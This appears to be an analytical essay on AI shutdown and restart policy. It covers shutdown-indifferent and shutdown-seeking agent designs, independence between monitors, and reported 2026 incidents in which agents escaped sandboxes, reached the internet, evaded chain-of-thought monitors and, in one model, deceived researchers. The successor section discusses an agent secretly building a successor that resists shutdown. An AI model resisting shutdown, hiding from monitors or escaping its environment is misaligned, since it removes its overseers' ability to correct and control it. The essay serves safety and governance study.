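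Lacking a preference between the two is different from considering them equally good. If the agent considered them equally good, one extra paperclip before midnight would give it a reason to delay. Thornley compares this lack of preference to a choice of ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. He may still have no preference after the shop adds chips to the mint. The agent's lack of preference would have to persist after any improvement, however large.

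Suppose a shop picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, and the owner offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours keeps his dollar. Thornley argues that, for the same reason, his agent would not give up anything to change when it is shut down. In the following case, resisting loses the agent one paperclip and makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of a late shutdown | Average |
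|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maker resists shutdown because resisting yields more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time, as if it could not affect when it stops. It allows shutdown because it then makes 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the shutdown is early, and 3 instead of 2 if it is late.

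Notice mainly changes the odds of an early or late shutdown, and this agent ignores those odds. A provider could tell both the supermarket and its planning agent 36 hours before a shutdown without giving the agent a reason to interfere.

The argument requires resistance to have some downside for the agent, which Thornley thinks is almost always true, since resisting takes time and computing power that the agent could use for its goal. An agent might still block its shutdown by accident. In his example, it builds a paperclip factory on top of the off button because that is the most convenient site. He proposes having several separate ways to shut the agent down.

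No one yet knows whether developers can train a capable agent to be like this. The proposed method lowers an agent's reward if it keeps choosing outcomes of the same length. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, obtained nearly ideal behaviour in small grid games where an agent collects coins. Those games are very different from handling money and medicine. Critics add that if training could instil the rule in an agent that does such work, developers might as well use it to teach honesty. Thornley answers that his rule is simpler than honesty and easier to reward accurately.

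Thorstad's own objection is that Thornley's agents perform worse. In one of these games, pressing a button gives the agent more time and therefore more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but Thornley's agents do so only about half the time, however many coins they would gain, even though agents can often do more good by working longer. This could be a nuisance in an ordering service. If the agents had to spend money to renew their software licence, they would let it lapse, and a person would have to renew it. But if people may need to withdraw a system, leaving the decision to renew to a person is closer to an advantage.

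### The successor objection

An agent that is indifferent to being shut down could still build a second agent that resists shutdown. Suppose the first agent's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips made in the long run, including those other machines make after it has stopped. A successor that resists shutdown would serve that goal well, and switching off the original would then achieve little.

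Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI system to make a new agent is to copy itself, and a copy would have the same restraint. To remove the restraint while keeping the abilities, it would probably have to run a training process. It would then have to make sure that the new agent pursues the intended goal, the same problem human developers face now. He also thinks people could watch for one activity, the production of unrestrained agents, more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

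A sharper version of the objection is that Thornley's agent would have reason to build its successor in secret. If people knew about the successor, they would fight it even if they never shut down the original. Secrecy would therefore be worth the extra effort at any given shutdown time, and the agent's reluctance to spend effort resisting shutdown would not rule it out. Thornley accepted that this was a good point that needed more thought. He answered provisionally that if the agent acted openly and people still let it run, this would suggest that they were willing to cooperate, so openness might turn out to be the better choice.

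That answer seems too hopeful for a successor that people would plainly oppose. The reply about copying is better, but an agent does not need to train a successor if it can hand its work to another company's model that never had the restraint. Thornley's proposal would remove one motive for interfering with a shutdown, but people would still have to control which other systems an agent can start or hire.

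### Telling people without helping the system

Providers cannot yet assume that their agents resemble the machine in the off-switch game or Thornley's agent. Until they can, they have to arrange the notice so that the system can do little with it.

The operator can restrict the system first and announce the shutdown afterwards. If cutting off payments and outside connections reduced the system's chances to prevent the shutdown to one-fiftieth of their earlier rate, a full day's notice would carry about the same 5 per cent risk as half an hour's notice without restrictions. The clinics would spend that day looking up old orders and staffing their telephones. But those who depend on the system would lose the restricted functions without notice, and those may be the functions they need most. The agents may also learn that restrictions usually come before a shutdown, as stock traders learned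 to expect a second halt after the first, so the restrictions have to hold even when the system expects to be shut down.

A separate channel lets the provider warn dependents while the system still has all its powers. A telephone call to the ward is a sensible way to give a hospital five minutes to send a nurse to an AI-controlled pump. This approach works badly when many dependents need warning. If each of the two hundred clinics had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning the shutdown somewhere the agents could read it, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 per cent.

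Secrecy also harms users. The provider can phone a supermarket chain, but it may not have a number for somebody who uses the service from home, so the smallest users will tend to hear last. Some will start work they can't finish, or pay for another month, while the company already knows the service is about to end. If its help desk runs on the same AI, a customer who asks whether the service will be available tomorrow may get a false answer, because nobody has told the help desk either. People who don't know a shutdown is coming also can't object to it, and letting them object is one purpose of a warning window. Once they find out, they will have less reason to believe the company's next announcement. A provider should therefore keep a shutdown secret for hours at most, and explain afterwards why it did so.

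Under **scheduled expiry**, permission to run lapses unless people renew it. The date is not secret, so the supermarket and the system both get months of notice, but the system gains less from it because nobody has to send a stop command on the day. The system would need to obtain a renewal to stay in service, so the people who decide on renewals, and the evidence they use, need the protection that the off switch would otherwise need. An agent might behave well only in the weeks before each decision, which is a reason to judge it on records from the whole period. Those who depend on the service face its possible end at every expiry date. A fixed date also does not help if the danger appears halfway through the term.

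For the clinics, the company could write expiry dates into its contracts and keep early shutdown for emergencies. In an emergency it would cut off payments and outside connections first, then tell the clinics and the agents at the same time. The agents need perhaps five minutes to close their orders. Even at the unrestricted rate of 0.1 openings an hour, a single agent would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding an opening in that time.

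## What if the replacement is unsafe too?

After the clinics' agents have closed their orders and stopped, the company will want to replace them, and the obvious choice is a newer model from the same developer. The newer model will usually be more capable, so it can do more harm if it has the same fault. A company could replace several faulty models this way, stopping each in time, and still fail to stop the last one in time.

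### An AI that tries to switch itself off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes a stop that would come before that last model. An AI's first goal would be to get itself shut down, and it would do the work people wanted only if it failed. People would make shutdown hard enough that a system of ordinary ability would give up and do the work. A system much more capable than its developers expected would manage to turn itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

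The design has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one and deals with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. Just outside the inner sandbox is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button. The developer makes the outer sandbox as strong as possible but keeps the inner one weak so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out of it.

Each dangerous ability therefore needs its own way out. If developers worry that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a public web page and tell the AI that visiting the page once will shut the AI down. If they worry that it might manipulate people, they can offer it puzzles about what other people think and want, and open the inner sandbox when it solves one. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person.

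The wording of the goal matters too. An AI whose only goal was to press the button might disable the shutdown so that it could press again, and one whose only goal was to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson had already proposed AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer credits them and a 2016 paper by Martin, Everitt and Hutter. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, so an AI that learns to hack will use the skill to open the safe. They also suggest letting the AI shut down as a reward for finishing enough useful tasks.

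They see two advantages in shutdown as a goal. It is easy to define, for instance as using less than a certain amount of computing power. It also prevents the AI from endlessly checking that it has met the goal, as an AI told to make a thousand paperclips might do by recounting them forever.

The best-known objection is that a shutdown-seeking AI has a reason to make people switch it off. An ordering agent with this goal might send a clinic 40,000 syringes because that would be the fastest way to get stopped. Goldstein and Robinson answer with a "slow shutdown", in which people cut the system's computing power until it can do almost nothing, without turning it fully off. Misbehaving then becomes a worse way to reach shutdown than doing the work. A staged shutdown that starts with restrictions might have the same effect. But Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, wants agents that try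 neither to prevent nor to cause the button being pressed, and a shutdown-seeking agent fails the second requirement by design.

Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. They think an AI that seeks permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. But in a staged shutdown, people usually hope to repair and restart the system, and an AI seeking permanent shutdown would want to prevent the restart.

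### The theorem and its four assumptions

Conitzer describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability, which he calls a *capabilities vector*. His informal theorem concludes that people will never create an AI with a dangerous list of scores ***c***. It holds if, for every such ***c***, there is a list ***a***, lower in every score, that meets four conditions:

- Any AI with scores of at least ***a*** can get out of the inner sandbox.
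- At some point, people will try an AI with scores ***b***, between ***a*** and ***c***, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
- That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
- People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Suppose somebody did create a dangerous AI. People must already have tried a weaker one that could get out of the inner sandbox. That AI would have pressed the button, and people would have stopped making stronger ones, so the dangerous AI can't exist.

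Suppose an AI can break out of the inner sandbox when it scores 40 for hacking, and becomes dangerous at 60. If a developer builds a model that scores 30 and then one that scores 50, the second switches itself off and everyone has a warning. If the scores go from 30 to 65 instead, the first model to break out is already dangerous.

Conitzer uses the theorem to show how much would have to go right. Even if each of the four conditions independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 66 per cent of the time. Events in 2026 give some idea of how realistic each condition is.

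Developers can only build an exit for a capability they have thought of. The Hugging Face attack depended on about 700 agents working together, which no score for a single agent would have shown. When OpenAI later set agents to attack its own defences, they found a way to exchange messages through the hardware they shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Conitzer more modestly hopes that even an incomplete set of exits could help, because an AI might happen to develop one of the expected abilities first.

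**Capability rises without large jumps.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High", one level lower. By August it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the night before publication, after a few days of results, and that staff were already working with the model by then. Astra scored 100 per cent on one test of turning known flaws into attacks, so the test could not measure how far its ability went beyond that level.

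The jumps between versions may also get larger. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that a later version was OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI.

An AI told to shut itself down might not do so. Current language models do not simply pursue whatever goal a prompt gives them. Conitzer gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective it receives. If it were told to shut down before working, it might delay the shutdown until it had finished the work, and change a great deal in the world while working. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal offers no protection from an AI that has some other goal and behaves well in tests so that people release it.

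An AI might also take too long to find the button. If finding it means solving a puzzle that takes years, the AI could shut itself down after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

**People then stop building stronger AI.** This looks like the weakest of the four. Conitzer fears that people would turn the system back on with a slightly stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this each time it escaped, until the system could do serious harm without reaching the button. He accepts a restart if people have first studied what happened and learned something that justifies it.

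OpenAI contained its agents on 20 July and released a more capable model 45 days later. This suggests that a developer will treat a stop as a reason to make repairs and carry on, though it isn't a clear case of the fault Conitzer describes, because Astra took no part in the attack and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in between. People would probably abandon a rule that one alarm ends all progress after the first false alarm, so the evidence they require before going on is what matters in practice.

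### Ten systems, one check

That evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the risk adds up over successive deployments. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company considers ten systems one after another. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a safety check misses 10 per cent of unsafe systems. The chance that a given system is unsafe and passes is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

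1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent.

A second check with the same miss rate cuts this chance to about 2 per cent if it is independent of the first, because an unsafe system now has to pass both. If the two checks miss exactly the same systems, the chance stays at 18 per cent.

Repeated attempts also make a check less reliable. If developers adjust an unsafe model after each rejection without removing the fault, and the check has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the fault each time, the model has a 41 per cent chance of passing within five attempts. Rechecks of a failed model should therefore include some tests that nobody used while repairing it.

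Monitors built from the same family of models are likely to share blind spots, and even two monitors from different companies can fail together if both rely on the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. During sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. These tests were artificial, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, but a check that reads only the chain of thought is becoming less useful.

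The risk that a replacement is also unsafe matters more as AI takes over the checking. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that shutdown-seeking systems that people have already vetted could help design the environments for new ones. Both ideas would save much human effort but could also pass a blind spot from one generation of AI to the next.

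A company can measure how often two checks miss the same faults by planting known faults and recording which ones each check misses. Suppose it plants 100 faults and each monitor misses ten. If the monitors were independent, they would both miss about one. If they both miss eight, the second monitor lowers the risk over ten systems only from 18 to about 15 per cent. The bank's list of payments may catch fewer faults than a clever second model and still be the better addition, because it comes from outside and is less likely to miss the same faults as the first monitor.

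### Is the previous version safe?

The usual remedy for a bad software update is to restore the previous version, but this can make matters worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described an expensive example in its 2013 order against the broker Knight Capital.

Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code replaced a function that Knight had not used for years, but reused the signal that had once switched that function on. On 1 August 2012, the signal started the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without registering that customers already had their shares.

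Staff looking for the cause removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old function, and incoming orders then triggered it on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

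Knight's old code had been harmless only as long as nothing sent it that signal. An older AI model's safety record likewise covers only the tools, permissions and instructions it had at the time. If the clinics' company has since raised the payment limit from $500 to $20,000, last year's model has never run with the higher limit. Going back safely means either restoring the old permissions too, or testing the old model with the current permissions as if it were a new system.

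An older model can also be worse in ways its successor's developers tried to fix. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and its *Safety overview*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | GPT-6 Astra (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for hacking ability | High | Critical |
| Refused forbidden hacking requests from users trying to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task | 56% of tests | No tests |
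| Revealed incriminating information in its chain of thought | More often | Less often |

The attack test used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July incident, with the normal safeguards switched off. OpenAI built the attack test after that incident, so it shows that Astra avoids a known failure but provides less evidence about unknown ones. Even so, an operator who withdrew Astra and went back to Sol would get a model that is worse at hacking and easier to monitor, but much more prone to go beyond its task. Sol might be the safer choice for a service with no outside connections, and Astra for one that handles payments all day.

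### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Successive models from one developer tend to share training data, methods and the programs that score their answers. If a scoring program rewards cheating that nobody has noticed, every model trained with it may learn to cheat. This common-cause failure, spread over time, changes the earlier arithmetic. The second column below assumes that either all ten systems have the same fault or none do, and that the check either always misses it or never does.

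| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one unsafe system passes | 18% | 2% |
| Average number of unsafe systems that pass | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If one unsafe system has passed, chance that the version before it is unsafe | About 2% | 100% |

The average number of unsafe systems is the same in both columns, because in the 2 per cent of cases where a shared fault gets through, all ten systems have it. The first row makes a shared fault look less dangerous, but when one gets through, there is no safe version to go back to. Real generations lie somewhere between the two columns, and a developer seldom knows where.

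A change in the outside world can have the same effect. Conitzer considers a case where an AI that people had come to depend on suddenly reached the button. They could return to a slightly weaker model that had never reached it, but if the AI succeeded because of a newly published discovery, the weaker model might now succeed too. A newly published way around a safeguard could likewise affect several generations at once.

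New versions inherit good behaviour less reliably. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks later the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive the company's researchers. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but a developer that had relied on the previous version's results would have missed it.

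A simple ordering program or the telephone line would therefore probably be a safer fallback for the clinics than an earlier model from the same developer, as in Scher's proposal. The program or the telephone line would be worse at the job, though.

### OpenAI's stops and restarts after 20 July

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work after it contained the July attack. According to its 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026), it shut off and encrypted the internal research model that had caused most of the damage and barred its own researchers from using it. It also stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, it paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

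The table shows what OpenAI restarted or released afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI restarted or released | Condition it gave |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | Research that runs code or uses tools, one kind of work at a time | New controls on isolation and internet access |
| August, after two weeks | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
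| 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" |
| 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | Repairs after simulated attacks, tighter limits on internet access, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
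| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | More monitoring and stricter filters |

OpenAI was the judge every time. It used outside testers before releasing Astra, but it decided for itself whether their findings were good enough.

The 28 August restart shows why the wording of a condition matters. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that the large run would wait while smaller runs tested the safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. When it announced the restart, it described the requirement as the safety and security of the training environment. The same document included good alignment results for Astra but no alignment results for the large run, which was meant to produce future versions. Such results may well exist, but OpenAI never said in August how much evidence would be enough, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the run met the original condition or an easier one.

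Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the standard itself, the Preparedness Framework, during the pause because models were reaching thresholds that dated mostly from 2023. That was a good reason, but it would be better to finish the rules before judging a model as important as Astra, or to apply both versions and require the model to pass the stricter one.

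OpenAI paused training of its most capable models 23 days after the large run restarted, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause lasted 11 days, and the GPT-6.1 decision became public during that time.

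The preparation for the second restart was in some ways more convincing. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. That result is useful, but it doesn't rule out a difficult route that goes unnoticed or an easy one that monitors notice too late.

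OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no warning window in which to object. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. A weakness like that defeats every monitor that relies on the same records. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

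Under the strongest and simplest condition, OpenAI now trains its leading models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. An inspector could check this much more easily than whether a model is aligned. OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be. OpenAI could therefore drop the new rule through the same sort of judgement that allowed the earlier restarts.

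GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The launch figures that InfoCity lists mainly cover cost, office documents, programming and science. The most useful figure for judging the restart would be how often the new model exceeded its authority in the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

### The pressure to resume

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how NASA came to accept a recurring fault. Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to hold back hot gas, and the design allowed for no damage to them. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated how much more the seal could survive, and judged the next flight safe. When erosion returned, they compared it with what they had already accepted. In 1985, after gas had burned through one seal and damaged its backup,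 NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each later flight. In January 1986, the seals in one joint failed after a freezing night, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*. She found that each decision followed procedure and looked reasonable next to the one before, although schedules and budgets shaped what people considered reasonable. She did not find that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it. They later testified that they felt expected to prove the launch unsafe, instead of having to prove it safe as usual.

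At OpenAI, agents got onto the internet from supposedly closed systems in May, July and September, and the test agents then found further routes. Unlike NASA, the company stopped work twice and eventually removed the internet connection. The risk is in how staff judge the next few incidents. If agents get out for a few minutes in the spring and somebody calls this minor compared with the Hugging Face incident, staff will be measuring the fault against the last one they accepted.

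Developers have serious reasons for resuming. A pause also holds up safety research, which is why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. The company argues that models with Astra's abilities should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. There are also financial reasons to resume. OpenAI acknowledged that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when OpenAI announced its August pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

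Anthropic had already loosened its commitment to pause. It used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on dangerous capabilities, to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

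The argument has some merit, because Conitzer's theorem also fails if one developer stops and another goes on. But if every leading company adopted the same exception, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. The events of August also weaken the argument a little. OpenAI paused while its main rival did not, and still released Astra on 3 September. A developer can evidently manage a two-week pause, though perhaps not a six-month one.

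On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, postponing *pretraining* of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. More than a hundred employees are moving to safety and related work, joining dozens who have already moved. This is a substantial use of the time, but Amodei's satisfaction is no more precise a criterion than OpenAI's.

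Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before each new leading model can help build later ones. The wait is in effect a warning window between generations, and it makes people more likely to finish evaluating one model before they use it to create a stronger one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. In the Hugging Face incident, two weeks passed between the first note that an agent left for others and the day agents reached the internet, so a 14-day window would have closed just as the serious behaviour began.

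### Making the second shutdown as easy as the first

A second shutdown tends to be harder because more people depend on the system by then. In the earlier choice between stopping at once and never stopping, stopping has the lower expected loss when the probability *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*),

where *C* is the cost of a needless stop and *H* the harm from a real danger. If the harm is 100 times the cost of a stop, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough. Suppose the clinics then close their telephone line because the new agents work so well, and a needless stop becomes ten times as expensive. The company would now need a 9 per cent chance. Evidence that was strong enough to stop the first system would no longer stop its replacement.

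The restart criteria should therefore keep *C* from growing. The clinics' company could refuse to restart unless the fallback is still staffed, and could hold an unannounced day without agents soon afterward. It should also test the stop command on the replacement before giving it any accounts, since a command that halted the old agents may not reach the new ones.

The company should write the criteria before the first shutdown and allow itself to tighten them during a pause but not to relax them. Where possible, the criteria should be numerical. If an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a dangerous action, the true rate of dangerous runs is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred clean runs would therefore rule out only rates above about 3 per cent. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 is dangerous, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs, and it has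 to check them against something other than the agents' own logs. Even 30,000 clean runs are weak evidence if the agents can tell that they are being tested, or if the tests leave out whatever went wrong.

The tests have to cover the behaviour that caused the stop as well as the part that broke, as OpenAI's short-lived restart on 7 July showed. Someone who did not make the repairs should verify them before the restart, and the clinics should see the findings in time to object.

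The company should restore the agents' powers in steps, reversing the order in which it removed them. The agents would first look up old orders, then draft new ones for people to approve, then make payments up to $200. Each step would last a fixed time, and the automatic trip would stay at least as sensitive as before. People will be strongly tempted to make it less sensitive, because they will remember the false alarms and the new model will have passed its tests.

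To guard against the drift that Vaughan described, the company should compare every new incident with the original standard and require a stronger remedy when the same kind of fault returns. If an agent again tried to open an outside account, the company would have to go beyond another software repair and stop the agents from making payments until it had a different payment method, such as one in which the bank accepts only suppliers that a clinic has approved by telephone.

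## Who may order a shutdown, and who can delay it?

So far, the clinics' company has decided when its agents stop and start again. An order to stop could come from the engineer on call, the company's leadership, a customer or a government.

| Who | Speed | Knowledge | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Minutes | Reads the logs, but may not know what the clinics need that day | May face blame for a needless stop or a missed danger |
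| Company leadership | Up to an hour, or longer at night | Knows the contracts and finances, but has the evidence second-hand | Loses revenue from a stop, while strangers may bear much of the harm from delay |
| Customer | Seconds, for its own accounts | Sees what the agents do to it and nothing else | Suffers from a dangerous agent and from a missing service |
| Government | Hours or days | Relies on the company's reports, but may know of threats elsewhere | Answers to the public, and may have political reasons to favour or punish a company |

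A clinic can revoke the agents' access to its bank account without asking anyone, but the agents keep working at the other 199 clinics. The company should therefore treat it as an alarm if several customers disconnect within an hour.

The engineer is the fastest of the four who can stop the whole service, but she may wait for permission. On 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and the disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, connected to it by pipelines, kept producing oil, which helped feed the fire. Their managers delayed stopping production partly because they looked to superiors onshore for instructions.

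In Toyota's car plants, by contrast, any worker who notices a fault can pull a cord without asking permission, and a team leader comes to look. The line keeps moving for a short time, then stops by itself unless the leader has dealt with the fault.

A small calculation shows why the number of people who must agree matters. Suppose three people look at every alarm, and each would order a stop for 70 per cent of real dangers and 5 per cent of false alarms. As in the earlier model, 5 per cent of alarms are real, and a danger that isn't stopped does 100 times the harm *C* of a needless stop.

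| Rule | Real dangers stopped | False alarms that cause a stop | Expected loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may order a stop | 97% | 14% | 0.27*C* |
| Two must agree | 78% | 0.7% | 1.09*C* |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.01% | 3.29*C* |

These figures depend on the three judging independently. If they all read the same logs and made the same mistakes, the rule would make no difference, and the loss would be 1.55*C* in every row. The company gains most from letting several people order a stop when those people see different evidence, as a clinic, a bank and an engineer do.

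### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. By 5 October, it had at least 11 cosponsors from both parties but had not received a roll-call vote, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

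The sponsors' text of 13 July covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The bill imposes duties on any company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt, and the department would update the definitions annually. The clinics' company would almost certainly be too small to be covered, but the developer of the model behind its agents might be large enough.

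A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graded measures, such as throttling, disabling a capability, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. The rules would need to require a check of any earlier version before work moves to it. The bill calls the graded measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which echoes the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 report.

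The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
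- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary can order a shutdown before anyone is hurt, because concealment is sufficient grounds. However, the Secretary cannot order one based only on a forecast of danger. If tests showed that a model could help build a weapon, but the model had so far behaved as intended, there would be no incident on which to base an order.

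The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has a veto, but the bill sets no time limit for consulting them, so a slow reply could delay the order. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The listed options range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. Throttling is not listed, though a proportionate order could presumably require it.

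The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail and the shutdown would continue. The clinics' procedure also defaults to stopping when a deadline expires. The company would have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no criteria for restarting the model and no end date for an order.

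Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. A company with annual revenue above about $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make a large developer switch off its main product. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, and that threat may matter more.

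### Would it have reached the July break-in?

The sponsors' text predates Hugging Face announcing the break-in by three days, so they did not write it with that incident in mind. The bill would have covered the incident only on a favourable reading.

The main obstacle is that covered incidents exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment, which agents have left once they reach the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking a test because they broke into Hugging Face to look for help with it. Officials could answer that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion whenever a system reaches outside its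 test environment.

Another difficulty is that the bill may not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The bill defines a covered system by its computing cost alone, but it defines a covered company by the technology the company offers to others, so it is unclear whether such a company's unreleased models count. This might not have mattered in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. But the bill would not apply to a developer that kept its only powerful system for its own research.

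Even if the bill had applied, the reports it requires would have come late, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The table applies that deadline, and a 48-hour deadline that California is considering, to the three occasions when OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble before the theft. It assumes that the staff recognised each one as reportable.

| Staff notice signs of trouble | Report due within 48 hours | Report due within 15 days |
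|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 28 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 29 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | 7 July | 20 July |

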